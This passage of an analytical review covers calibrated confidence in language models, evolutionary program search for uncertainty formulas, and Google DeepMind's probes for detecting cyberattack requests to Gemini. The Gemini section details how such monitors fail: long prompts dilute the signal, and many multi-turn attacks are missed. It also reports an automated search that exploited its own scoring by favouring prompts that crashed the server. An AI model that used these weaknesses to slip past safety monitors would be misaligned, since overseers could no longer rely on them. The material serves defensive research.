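| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 36 | 42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 10 | 38 |
| Separate language model | 0.66 | 0.58 | 7 | 24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 3 | 21 |

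A formula that averages token probabilities ranked answers best on questions like those used in training. RLCR did better on the new datasets, where its AUROC hardly fell. This reverses the usual result, in which a trained detector ranks answers better than the formula on familiar questions but worse on new ones. With RLCR, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent under the ordinary reward.

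The researchers suggest that it helps to have one model both solve the problem and reason about its doubts before stating its confidence. Without that reasoning, the calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points on familiar questions and from 21 to 26 on new ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

The results for mathematics were weaker. After training on maths problems, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.60 on new ones, while the separate language model reached 0.78 on familiar tasks. A version of RLCR that first imitated written examples of uncertainty analysis also reached 0.78 on familiar tasks, and 0.66 on new ones. However, its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high.

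### Two repairs from 2026

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that RLCR could make a model less accurate. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 40.0 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest after ordinary training, but only 32.8 per cent after RLCR. They argue that in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy also tends to raise confidence, whereas calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the reasoning tokens and the tokens that state confidence. With DCPO, accuracy on the contest problems was 41.6 per cent, and the AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR.

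Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on the same collection of maths problems but did not find that loss of accuracy. Across eight maths tests, RLCR got 65.3 per cent right, DCPO 64.7 and ordinary training 64.2. RLCR's effect on accuracy may depend on details of the training and the tests.

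Before reinforcement learning, the three models in the study stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.3 has little chance to learn that doing so would earn a higher reward. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still stated one of a few high values most of the time. From an easier maths test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39 per cent, but its average confidence fell by only 10 per cent.

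Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60 per cent of the answers to a question are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The team then picks equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practises low confidence as often as high.

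This raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 on eight sets of general questions, and it cut the calibration error on the general questions from 31 points to 18. It also improved DCPO and the three other methods tested. But the best AUROC on the general questions was only 0.74, compared with 0.87 on maths. Imitation without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC on the general questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so the reinforcement learning seems to transfer better than the imitation.

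These repairs complicate Sutton's account. The model learns from experience, as he recommends, but the gains came from people who found where learning stalled and added knowledge about the training process, as Brooks's objection implies. They did not need to add knowledge about what a wrong answer looks like, so the method could in principle work for any subject with checkable answers.

### Whether a separate detector is still needed

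A model that states its confidence accurately might not need a separate detector. In Damani's experiment, the model's stated confidence outperformed both the probe and a second language model on new tasks. It also appears in the text, so a hospital that can't read the model's internal values can still use it. However, the hospital would depend on the developer to do the training, and later training could undo it.

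*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) objects that RLCR rewards calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so someone must check the result on separate data. That check requires a set of graded answers like those the model will give in use, but not a second detector running on every answer. If the stated confidence is too high, the hospital can correct it with a fitted curve, as it could any other score.

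If the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, though, the hospital needs another source of information about each answer, one whose mistakes differ from the model's. A probe on the same model's hidden states is only partly independent, because it depends on what that model has learned. A different language model is more independent, and Kapoor's results suggest that it can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones from about a thousand graded examples.

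Some checks on stated confidence don't require graded answers. Damani's team asked their model the same question several times and compared its confidence in different answers. If it gives 0.8 for "4 April" and 0.7 for "4 March", at least one number is too high, because only one date can be right and the two should total no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the confidences in competing answers added up to about 1. On new datasets they often added up to more, although training with the ordinary reward led to even larger totals. Agreement between samples can therefore reveal overconfidence that a single answer can't, which may be why Del and colleagues got their best results by combining it with stated confidence.

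## Evolutionary search for uncertainty formulas: the 2026 experiment

People had already chosen INTRA's form, so training determined only its weights. In program search, a language model writes the whole detector as a Python program, so the search determines the form too.

Seleznyov and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to design detectors of false statements this way. They released their paper in April 2026 and presented it in July at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that hand-engineered formulas may be brittle and hard to scale, and cite Sutton for the view that automated methods are more promising.

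### AlphaEvolve and EvoTune

The best-known program search is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any program. The software keeps a database of scored programs. It puts a few good ones into a prompt, asks a language model for an improved version, runs the new program and stores the result. A bad suggestion does little harm because it gets a low score.

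AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, which had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also wrote a rule of a few lines for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google's engineers chose this rule over one learned by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Seleznyov and colleagues hope to get the same combination of performance and interpretability for uncertainty estimation.

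The 2026 experiment ran its search with EvoTune, software from a different project. In *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) alternated search with learning. At intervals, they trained the language model on pairs of its own programs to make it more likely to write programs like the better one in each pair. They cite Sutton too, for the idea that search and learning strengthen each other. They tested three small language models on three puzzles: packing items into bins, planning a route through many cities and fitting blocks onto a grid. Search with training found better programs than search alone, and the gap usually widened as the number of programs grew.

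Seleznyov and colleagues chose EvoTune because it is easy to move between machines. They do not describe training the language model, so their experiment tests search without the learning that Surina and colleagues added to it.

### One round of the search

The search needs a starting formula, labelled data, a prompt and a language model. In most runs the starting formula was sequence probability. The data were the training claims from PopQA, the same dataset that Vazhentsev's team used to train its probes. Llama-3.1 8B had already processed each claim, and the researchers had stored its internal signals, so they could score a new program just by running it on those signals.

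Each round begins with the choice of one to four earlier programs as examples. The software keeps only the top-scoring share of the pool, and the size of that share depends on the round. It then draws from these programs at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

$$p(\text{program}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{score}}{T}\right).$$

If three programs have AUROCs of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78, and $T$ is 0.02, the software draws the best one about 67 per cent of the time, the second 24 per cent and the third 9 per cent. The smaller $T$ is, the more often the software draws the best program.

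The software puts the chosen programs and their scores into the prompt, which also describes the task, the available inputs and some guidelines. The language model writes two new programs. The software computes their AUROC on the PopQA claims and adds both programs to the pool for the next round. The researchers asked for only two programs at a time because the models often repeated the same idea, even at a high temperature.

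A typical run produced 1,000 programs over 500 rounds. It took about 24 hours on two A100 graphics processors, or cost about $50 in fees when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programs. The team did 20 runs with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 10 with five Claude models. They varied the prompt, the temperature and the number of examples between runs.

### Results on atomic claims

The researchers shortlisted the three programs from each Claude run that scored best on PopQA validation claims, 30 in total. The GPT-oss runs produced many near-duplicates, so they picked 16 varied programs by hand from the top scorers in those runs. They tested both shortlists on the nine datasets of atomic claims from Vazhentsev's benchmark. The search had used only PopQA, so the other eight datasets were unseen.

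The table gives the average AUROC over all nine datasets. It ranks the searched programs by their scores on these same tests.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude program, 1st of 30 | 0.734 |
| Claude program, 15th of 30 | 0.719 |
| Claude program, 30th of 30 | 0.710 |
| GPT-oss program, 1st of 16 | 0.708 |
| Sequence probability | 0.687 |
| GPT-oss program, 9th of 16 | 0.687 |
| Perplexity | 0.642 |
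| GPT-oss program, 15th of 16 | 0.620 |
| RAUQ | 0.618 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.599 |

The best Claude program beat sequence probability by almost five points of AUROC. The researchers checked each dataset by resampling its claims many times and recomputing the difference. The program was significantly better on six datasets, significantly worse on two, and tied on one. RAUQ, which took far more human design than sequence probability, did worse than it on six datasets and better on two.

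The headline figure of 0.734 is too optimistic because it comes from the program that scored best on the test. A hospital choosing a detector would have only the PopQA scores to go by, so it should expect something closer to the 15th program's 0.719. Surina and colleagues guarded against this problem in their own experiment by reporting the average of the 50 best programs over ten runs, since a single top score may be due to luck. Selection accounts for only part of the Claude programs' gain. Even the worst of the 30 beat sequence probability by more than two points, and the 15th had the same record as the first, with six wins, one tie and two losses.

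The GPT-oss programs are less convincing. The ninth of the 16 tied with sequence probability on all nine datasets, so it is probably the starting formula with a trivial change. The programs ranked 11th, 13th and 15th did worse than the starting formula.

The comparison also favored the searched programs. RAUQ was designed to judge an answer while the model generates it, but here the model only reads a claim that may come from somewhere else. The search tried a thousand candidate programs per run on this exact task. A more even comparison would have given a human designer the PopQA labels and a few weeks to find a formula for atomic claims.

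### Token position and a sum of 36 features

The prompt set the language models a limit of three features, meaning numbers computed from the model's signals. GPT-oss kept to the limit, but the Claude models generally did not, and their programs used 10 to 30 features or more. The Claude programs still did better on unfamiliar data.

Many of the GPT-oss programs relied on the position of each token. The best one averages the tokens' log-probabilities but gives exponentially more weight to later tokens. For illustration, suppose that each token counts twice as much as the one before, and that two claims of three tokens have the following probabilities:

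| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Weighted average of $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.96 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.32 |

Sequence probability cannot tell the two claims apart. The weighted formula treats the first as much more doubtful, because its unlikely token comes last.

Another GPT-oss program measures only whether the log-probabilities fall from the start of the claim to the end. It computes their correlation with token position and reverses the sign. The first claim in the table gets a score of 0.87 and the second −0.87. A claim with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9 also gets 0.87, although the model gave every token a high probability. Surprisingly, the formula still works, averaging 0.706 on the nine datasets.

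The reason may be how people write short claims. In "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", one of the benchmark's template sentences, the early tokens introduce the subject and the last one gives the fact that could be wrong. An unlikely token at the start often just means that the subject is obscure. If this explanation is right, the search found something useful about the format of atomic claims rather than about uncertainty in general.

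The best Claude program is close to a linear formula. It multiplies each of 36 features by a weight and adds up the results, and no single feature dominates. Its code is readable, but explaining why it flagged a particular claim requires looking at 36 small contributions.

Seleznyov and colleagues found it remarkable that such programs did not overfit, because fitting many features to one dataset usually hurts performance on others. They suggest that the language model's prior knowledge and the step-by-step selection of whole programs may have kept the search from fitting quirks of PopQA. A simpler explanation is that 36 weights are few compared with the thousands that a probe fits, and that the features may carry over to new data however the weights are set. The researchers ran a test that helps to decide between these explanations.

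### The same features with ordinary training

They took the features from two Claude programs, the first and the 15th of the 30, and discarded the weights. They then fitted new weights on the same PopQA training claims by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The new weights were barely correlated with the old ones (−0.23 for the first program and 0.06 for the 15th).

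The scores hardly changed. Averaged over the nine datasets, the first program scored 0.747 with its original weights and 0.743 with the regression's. The 15th scored 0.732 with its original weights and 0.741 with the regression's. (These averages come from the paper's dataset-by-dataset scores, and they are about 0.013 higher than the 0.734 and 0.719 that the paper gives for the same two programs in its main comparison. Rounding cannot explain a gap of that size, so the figures in this comparison should not be mixed with the earlier ones.)

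The paper concludes that the searched weights carry over slightly better to unfamiliar data. This is true of the first program, which averaged 0.736 on the eight unfamiliar datasets against 0.731 for the regression, but not of the 15th, which averaged 0.722 against 0.730. The search therefore contributed a good list of features, but a much simpler procedure would have set the weights as well.

The paper calls its programs unsupervised because they need no labelled answers to run. But the search selected the programs and their weights by their scores on labelled claims. RAUQ's designers also compared variants on labelled data, but they tried perhaps a dozen, while a search run tried a thousand. The programs should therefore be compared with probes trained on the same labels.

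### Searched programs and probes

The paper does not make that comparison, although four of its six authors had also worked on INTRA. Its strongest baseline is sequence probability. But Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their probes on the same nine datasets with the same Llama model, so the published scores can be put side by side. The next table separates the three heavily used datasets of template sentences from the other five unfamiliar ones. The first four rows use scores from Vazhentsev and colleagues, and the last four use scores from Seleznyov and colleagues.

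| Detector | PopQA (familiar) | Three template sets | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sheeps probe | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| INTRA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Claude program, 1st of 30 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Regression on its features | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Claude program, 15th of 30 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Regression on its features | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

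The two teams got different scores for the same method. Sequence probability scored 0.78 on PopQA in Vazhentsev's tests but 0.74 in Seleznyov's. Its average over all nine datasets was also about two points lower in Seleznyov's paper (0.687, compared with 0.709 in Vazhentsev's summary). A difference of two or three points between the upper and lower halves of the table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

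Some of the differences are larger than that. On familiar claims, the probes beat the searched programs by five to eight points. On the template sentences, the searched programs beat SAPLMA, a simple probe, and the best program leads it by about 15 points. The searched programs' scores drop less than SAPLMA's when the data change, which is an advantage for a detector that has to work on questions nobody predicted. INTRA has or shares the highest score in all three columns.

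The last column matters most for a hospital because it covers real-world claims, claims in 25 languages and claims taken from long answers. On these claims, the best searched program does no better than sequence probability. The win count is consistent with this. If the program's six wins include PopQA and the three template sets, where it clearly scored higher, then on the other five datasets it won two, tied one and lost two. Most of the reported improvement would then come from familiar claims and template sentences.

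In Vazhentsev's tests, asking Llama for a verdict in words averaged 0.747 over the nine datasets. This method needs neither search nor training, but it takes more computation per claim.

### Why hidden states did not help

INTRA uses hidden states, so a search with access to them should be able to find a comparable method. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this with GPT-oss. In every run, they let programs use each token's probability and the entropy at its position. They then added one further kind of input at a time and measured the best program's AUROC on PopQA test claims.

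| Additional input | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (sequence probability, no search) | 0.741 | 0.727–0.754 |
| Scores of the 512 likeliest tokens at each position | 0.783 | 0.769–0.796 |
| Attention maps | 0.751 | 0.738–0.767 |
| Hidden states from all layers | 0.741 | 0.727–0.754 |

One full search using hidden states produced no improvement over its starting point. Simple probes on the same model's hidden states reach almost 0.89 on PopQA in Vazhentsev's tests, so the information was there, but the search failed to extract it. The researchers read the programs and found that they kept reusing the same crude features, such as the average distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens.

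Sutton recommends both search and learning, but learning did far better on hidden states, probably because the signal of a false claim is spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in each Llama-3.1 8B hidden state. A standard fitting procedure can adjust 4,096 weights at once because it can calculate how each weight affects the error. A language model writing a Python program can't calculate this, so it is limited to summaries that sound sensible, such as a distance or an average, which discard most of the signal.

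The extra inputs may even have hindered the search. Weighting by token position needs only the token probabilities, which every run had, yet the runs with attention maps and hidden states scored lower than the run with extra token scores. However, the paper reports only one result for each setting, and the intervals probably reflect only the choice of test claims, so another run could turn out differently.

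The researchers also tried adding human knowledge about uncertainty estimation to the prompt. The best program then scored 0.768 (interval 0.755 to 0.780), compared with 0.787 (0.774 to 0.800) without it. Sutton would expect built-in knowledge to hold a search back, and this result is consistent with that, but the intervals overlap. Human knowledge did help AlphaEvolve. When Novikov and colleagues removed the problem-specific context from its prompts, it did worse on both of the mathematical problems they tested, and they got better results on some matrix problems by putting their own ideas into the starting program. GPT-oss had presumably been trained on much of the uncertainty literature already, so repeating it in the prompt may have added little except a bias towards familiar formulas.

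### Longer answers

The team's second task was selective prediction, in which a detector decides which of a model's own answers to withhold. People designed most of the existing formulas for this task. The tests covered question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation. Answers averaged up to 140 tokens, compared with 10 to 25 for the claims.

The researchers first reused the programs they had found on atomic claims. They then ran new searches with GPT-oss, scoring candidate programs on training data from CoQA (questions in a conversation) and SAMSum (summaries of chats). The table shows the average prediction-rejection ratio the paper reports over ten test sets.

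| Detector | Origin | Average PRR |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | designed | 0.546 |
| Sequence probability × expected rank | searched on this task | 0.546 |
| Sequence probability × mean entropy | searched on this task | 0.546 |
| Sequence probability | designed | 0.544 |
| Claude program, 1st of 30 | searched on claims | 0.543 |
| Perplexity | designed | 0.540 |
| GPT-oss program, 1st of 16 | searched on claims | 0.525 |
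| GPT-oss program using the trend in probabilities | searched on claims | 0.504 |

In this experiment, the search only matched the hand-engineered formulas. The two new programs also resemble formulas a person would write. One multiplies sequence probability by mean token entropy, two signals that Fomicheva's team had already used for translation in 2020. The new programs' one practical advantage over RAUQ is that they do not need attention maps.

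The programs based on token position did worst, as expected if they had learned the format of short claims. The best GPT-oss program scored 0.677 on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, compared with 0.791 for sequence probability. The program that uses only the trend in probabilities had the lowest average score of any detector tested. The best Claude program, which uses 36 features, averaged within 0.001 of sequence probability and scored slightly higher on arithmetic, the task with the longest answers.

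These scores are strangely high for a prediction-rejection ratio. Sequence probability gets 0.899 on arithmetic, but Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 0.310 for it on arithmetic problems with the same Llama model when they tested RAUQ. Even an attention formula that came last on atomic claims gets 0.875. Withholding answers at random should score 0, so a weak detector is unlikely to come so close to 1. The scores look more like the average quality of the answers that remain, without the correction for random and ideal withholding. If so, much of each score reflects how good Llama is at the task.

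If so, the differences between detectors are larger than they appear. But the correction would not change which detector is ahead on any test set, and those rankings are slightly more favorable to the search. The program that uses expected rank beat sequence probability on eight of the ten test sets, but never by more than 0.007 on the paper's scale. It was ahead by only 0.001 on CoQA and SAMSum, the two datasets on which the search scored its candidates.

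The two tasks together suggest why the search did well on claims. Few people had designed formulas for judging isolated claims, so there was room for improvement, and some of the improvement came from a regularity in how claims are worded. Researchers had been refining formulas for a model's own answers for years, and 1,000 attempts by GPT-oss added almost nothing. The second search did not use the Claude models, which wrote much better programs for claims, so a stronger search might have done more.

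### Better models and longer searches

Seleznyov and colleagues argue that program search will scale because language models keep improving, but their results only partly support this. The Claude programs clearly beat those of GPT-oss, a smaller open model, but the newest Claude model, Opus 4.6, was not the best in its family. The researchers measured whether longer programs scored higher, as a sign that a model could make good use of extra complexity. They found a consistent link for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but none for Opus 4.6. In the run they examined closely, Opus 4.6's programs clustered around AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.50, regardless of length.

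The ten Claude runs were split among five models, about two runs each, so they are weak evidence about any one model. Program length is also only a rough measure of complexity. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.6 wrote less varied programs, but they did not test this.

Search software can counter a lack of variety. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) keeps several separate populations of programs that only occasionally exchange their best members. It also stores the best program of each type, so that an unusual approach survives even when a more common one scores higher. When progress stalls, it temporarily shifts toward trying new ideas. With an open model of 30 billion parameters, it beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on two circle-packing problems, at roughly a tenth of the cost of using a leading commercial model. When the team removed parts of the system one at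 a time, no single part accounted for the results.

Seleznyov's team compared how sequence probability and the programs from one GPT-oss run ranked 5,536 claims. Several programs were about as accurate as sequence probability, but their rankings had almost no correlation with its ranking. Two detectors of similar accuracy that make different mistakes should do better together than either does alone. The paper does not test this, but searching for a single best program may discard others that would improve existing formulas when combined with them.

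On other problems, stronger models do seem to search better. In AlphaEvolve's tests, using only a small language model made the results worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two OpenAI coding models the same settings and budget of 40 million tokens on a circle-packing problem. GPT-5.2-codex scored 2.631 and the smaller GPT-5.1-codex-mini scored 2.612, compared with AlphaEvolve's earlier 2.636. The larger model also cost about nine times as much, $391 against $42. No published follow-up appears to have repeated the search for uncertainty formulas with newer models, so it is not known whether Opus 4.6 was an exception.

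The paper also lacks the most important evidence for testing Sutton's prediction that general methods keep improving as they use more computation. It does not show how the best score changed between round 50 and round 500, or whether it was still rising at the end. Surina and colleagues reported results after 9,600, 16,000 and 22,400 programs. Seleznyov's runs stopped at about 1,000, whereas even AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. A search 100 times as long would cost about $5,000 in model fees at Sonnet 4.5's price. That is cheap compared with a researcher's salary, and it would show whether the scores level off.

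All of the programs also use signals from a single language model with 8 billion parameters. The ranking of hand-engineered formulas can change with the model, as it did for RAUQ and sequence probability between the small and large versions of Llama. A program with 36 weights chosen to suit one model's probabilities could easily be more sensitive to such a change. But someone with labelled claims could run a new search for each new model in a day, and Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available to the company's cloud customers. A researcher whose hand-engineered formula stops working has to think of another one.

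## Automated search for misuse detectors in Gemini

Seleznyov's team compared the programs its search found with formulas that people had designed for somewhat different tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides a closer comparison. The team designed new probes by hand, used AlphaEvolve to search for others, and tested them all on the same data.

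These probes detect harmful requests rather than uncertainty. They read the hidden states that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes for a user's prompt and estimate whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. The design problem is much like that of building a probe for false claims. In both cases, the designer has to reduce thousands of numbers per token to one score, using a limited set of labelled examples, and the probe has to work on inputs unlike those examples. Detecting misuse is harder in one respect, because people disguise harmful requests.

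Cybersecurity is also difficult for a detector because a student who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much of the same vocabulary as someone planning a break-in. The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 prompts, almost all short, and tested them on nine sets. Some of the test prompts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all harmless computer code.

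### The seed probe and the rolling-window probe

The search started from an attention probe, a design that other researchers had already published. A small neural network first turns the hidden state of each token $j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. The probe has several heads, and each head $h$ uses two learned vectors, $q_h$ and $v_h$, to compute an importance $q_h^\top y_j$ and a value $v_h^\top y_j$ for every token. It then averages the values, giving important tokens more weight, and the probe adds up the heads:

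$$f(S) = \sum_{h} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)}.$$

Taking a weighted average over tokens works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens, each with a value of 4 and a weight of 20, and every other token has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. With 100 other tokens, the average is (800 − 100)/(200 + 100), or about 2.3, and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the same request.

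The researchers' own design computes the weighted average within a short window and slides the window along the prompt. For one head, with weights $\alpha_j$ and values $v_j$, the average for the window of $w$ tokens ending at position $t$ is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

and the score is the highest $\bar v_t$ anywhere in the prompt. The team used windows of ten tokens. In the example, the best window contains exactly the ten harmful tokens, so the score is 4 however much code surrounds them. The idea of taking the highest average over all windows came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025).

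The team also tried a simpler rule, MultiMax, in which each head takes the value of its highest-scoring token. A single odd token can cause an error, so errors are more likely on very long prompts. A probe trained and run with MultiMax flagged 7.8 per cent of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2 per cent for the rolling-window probe.

### The searched probe

AlphaEvolve wrote and tested about 2,500 programs in one large run. Each program defined a probe's structure, and ordinary training fitted the probe's weights before the software scored it. Seleznyov's search had no training step, which may explain why it gained nothing from hidden states. The DeepMind search also started from a probe that worked on short prompts, while Seleznyov's had to find a use for hidden states from scratch.

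Early in the run, AlphaEvolve produced a version of MultiMax with an extra step that learned how much weight to give each head. The researchers had found MultiMax themselves, but they had given AlphaEvolve only the attention probe. Taking a maximum over parts of a text is an old technique in text classification, and AlphaEvolve's language model had probably seen it many times in training, which makes the rediscovery less impressive.

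The last program in the run is more complicated. For each token, it computes several values and multiplies each by a learned gate, a positive number that can strengthen or weaken it. It then keeps both the highest and the lowest result for each value across the prompt, so that strong evidence of harmlessness can count too. Its training includes penalties for large weights and for values that measure the same thing.

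### A tie between the designers and the search

The researchers combined the errors on the nine test sets into one weighted figure. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, because real attacks are rare and a detector that often interrupts innocent users is useless. Flagging a harmless question about security counted less than either of these errors.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The "prompted" detectors are general language models that read the user's prompt and judge it in words.

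| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.21 |
| Seed probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Rolling-window probe, MultiMax rule in use | 1.9 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 2.50 |
| Searched probe, end of run | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
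| Rolling-window probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Searched probe, early in run | 1.1 | 7.8 | 33.2 | 2.87 |
| Seed probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |

(The stated weights and the published error rates give higher totals than these, about 3.1 for Flash and 4.2 for the final searched probe, so the paper must combine some of the sets in a way it doesn't describe.)

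The search reduced the seed probe's error from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, mostly by fixing its failure on long attacks. The researchers' two designs reached 2.50 and 2.64 per cent. The researchers chose the 2.64 version for further work because the other design's error varied much more between training runs.

Differences this small could easily be luck. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run that did best on validation data. This selection lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 points compared with a typical run, several times the gap between the searched probe and either of the researchers' designs. To compare two designs, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 runs of each, picked each design's best run by validation error and checked which had the lower test error. The rolling-window probe beat the searched one 51 per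 cent of the time, so neither was clearly better than the other. Both were clearly better than the seed probe, which the searched probe beat more than 96 per cent of the time.

The conditions were not quite equal. The team ran the search early in the project, with different error weights and without the multi-turn conversations it later added to the training data. The team retrained the searched probes on the final data, but the search might have found a better structure if it had used that data from the start. However, the search scored its candidates partly on long prompts, so it selected for a structure that could handle them, even though none of the probes compared were trained on such prompts. The researchers presumably had the same advantage, since they designed their probes with the long-prompt problem in mind.

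Kramár and colleagues then tested the designs on twelve public datasets, using a different model, Gemma-2 9B. The seed probe and the searched probes both had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for plain logistic regression. The dataset closest to uncertainty estimation was TruthfulQA, which is about true and false answers. The searched probe scored 0.95 on it, the seed probe 0.94 and logistic regression 0.93. The search had solved the problem of long prompts swamping short requests, and its solution added almost nothing where that problem didn't arise.

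### More training instead of a better design

Sutton might have recommended training the seed probe on long prompts without changing its structure. The team tried this too, and the error fell to 2.38 per cent, slightly lower than for any redesigned probe. But training cost 22 times as much. The hidden states of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

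People avoided most of that compute by building in one rule, that a harmful request remains harmful when someone surrounds it with unrelated code. This rule has few exceptions, which makes it similar to the physical symmetries that Cranmer defends. If training on long prompts took 22 times less compute, the seed probe would do at least as well without the rule, as Sutton would expect.

Training without long prompts also made the search possible, because AlphaEvolve had to train and score thousands of probes, and long prompts would have multiplied the compute required. The researchers stored Gemini's hidden states on disk so they didn't have to rerun the model for each new program.

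Better structure didn't help much with conversations that become harmful only over several turns. The searched probe missed 32 per cent of them and the rolling-window probe 26 per cent, while prompted Flash missed 14 per cent. The probes had only 41 such conversations to learn from, so they may have been limited by too little data, as Rogers would expect.

### Noise, loopholes and human work

Kramár and colleagues report that the best program closed about half the gap between the seed probe and a perfect detector on the search's own error measure, but just over a quarter on the final measure. They think that a large early improvement came partly from lucky starting weights. Because the search builds on its top-scoring programs, it also builds on those that scored well by luck.

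The team trained each candidate several times and averaged the results, which is the usual remedy for noisy scores. Averaging makes each score more reliable but leaves less computation for trying new programs. To judge how much averaging was worthwhile, the team simulated a simplified search in which they knew the size of the noise.

The early searched probe, with an error of 2.87 per cent, had already achieved about two thirds of the improvement on the final measure. The rest of the run reduced the error by another 0.34 points, less than the average gain from picking a good training run. The late programs also became strange, with comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The researchers attribute this to one of their prompts, in which they asked for crazy ideas. A longer search might have kept improving the probe, but one run isn't enough to tell.

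An automated search can also exploit mistakes in its own scoring. This happened in a companion search, in which AlphaEvolve wrote difficult test prompts for the detectors. Some early prompts crashed the server meant to answer them, and the scoring software counted a missing answer as a success, so the search began to favour prompts that caused crashes. The team changed the scoring to count missing answers as failures, and reports that surprises like this were common.

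A search for uncertainty detectors could go wrong in the same way. If the software computes AUROC only over the claims for which a program returns a number, a program that fails on difficult claims would get a higher AUROC than one that scores every claim, and the search would carry that failure into new programs. A person designing such a formula would notice that it often returned nothing, but a search guided only by AUROC would not detect this.

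For these reasons the researchers used AlphaEvolve in stages. They designed the scoring, did a small run, checked the best programs on measures the search wasn't optimising, worked out why those measures lagged behind, then repeated the process with a larger run. Larger runs exposed new bottlenecks in the software, which they also had to fix. They recommend this routine to others but warn that the overhead is large. This fits Brooks's objection to Sutton, because the researchers no longer had to invent a structure but did have to build a test that the search couldn't exploit. However, they can reuse the test for the next model, so the total work saved should grow with each reuse.

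### Sending doubtful requests to a larger model

Prompted Flash had the lowest error of any single detector, but running it on every request would be expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, because Gemini has already computed the hidden states. They combined the two in a cascade. The system allows requests whose probe score is below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as harmful, and sends only those in between to Flash.

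To choose the thresholds, the researchers sorted the validation prompts by probe score and began by sending all of them to Flash. They then replaced Flash's decisions with the probe's, working inward from both ends of the ranking. At each step, they chose the end where this added the least error per Flash call saved. This procedure finds the lowest error available for each number of Flash calls.

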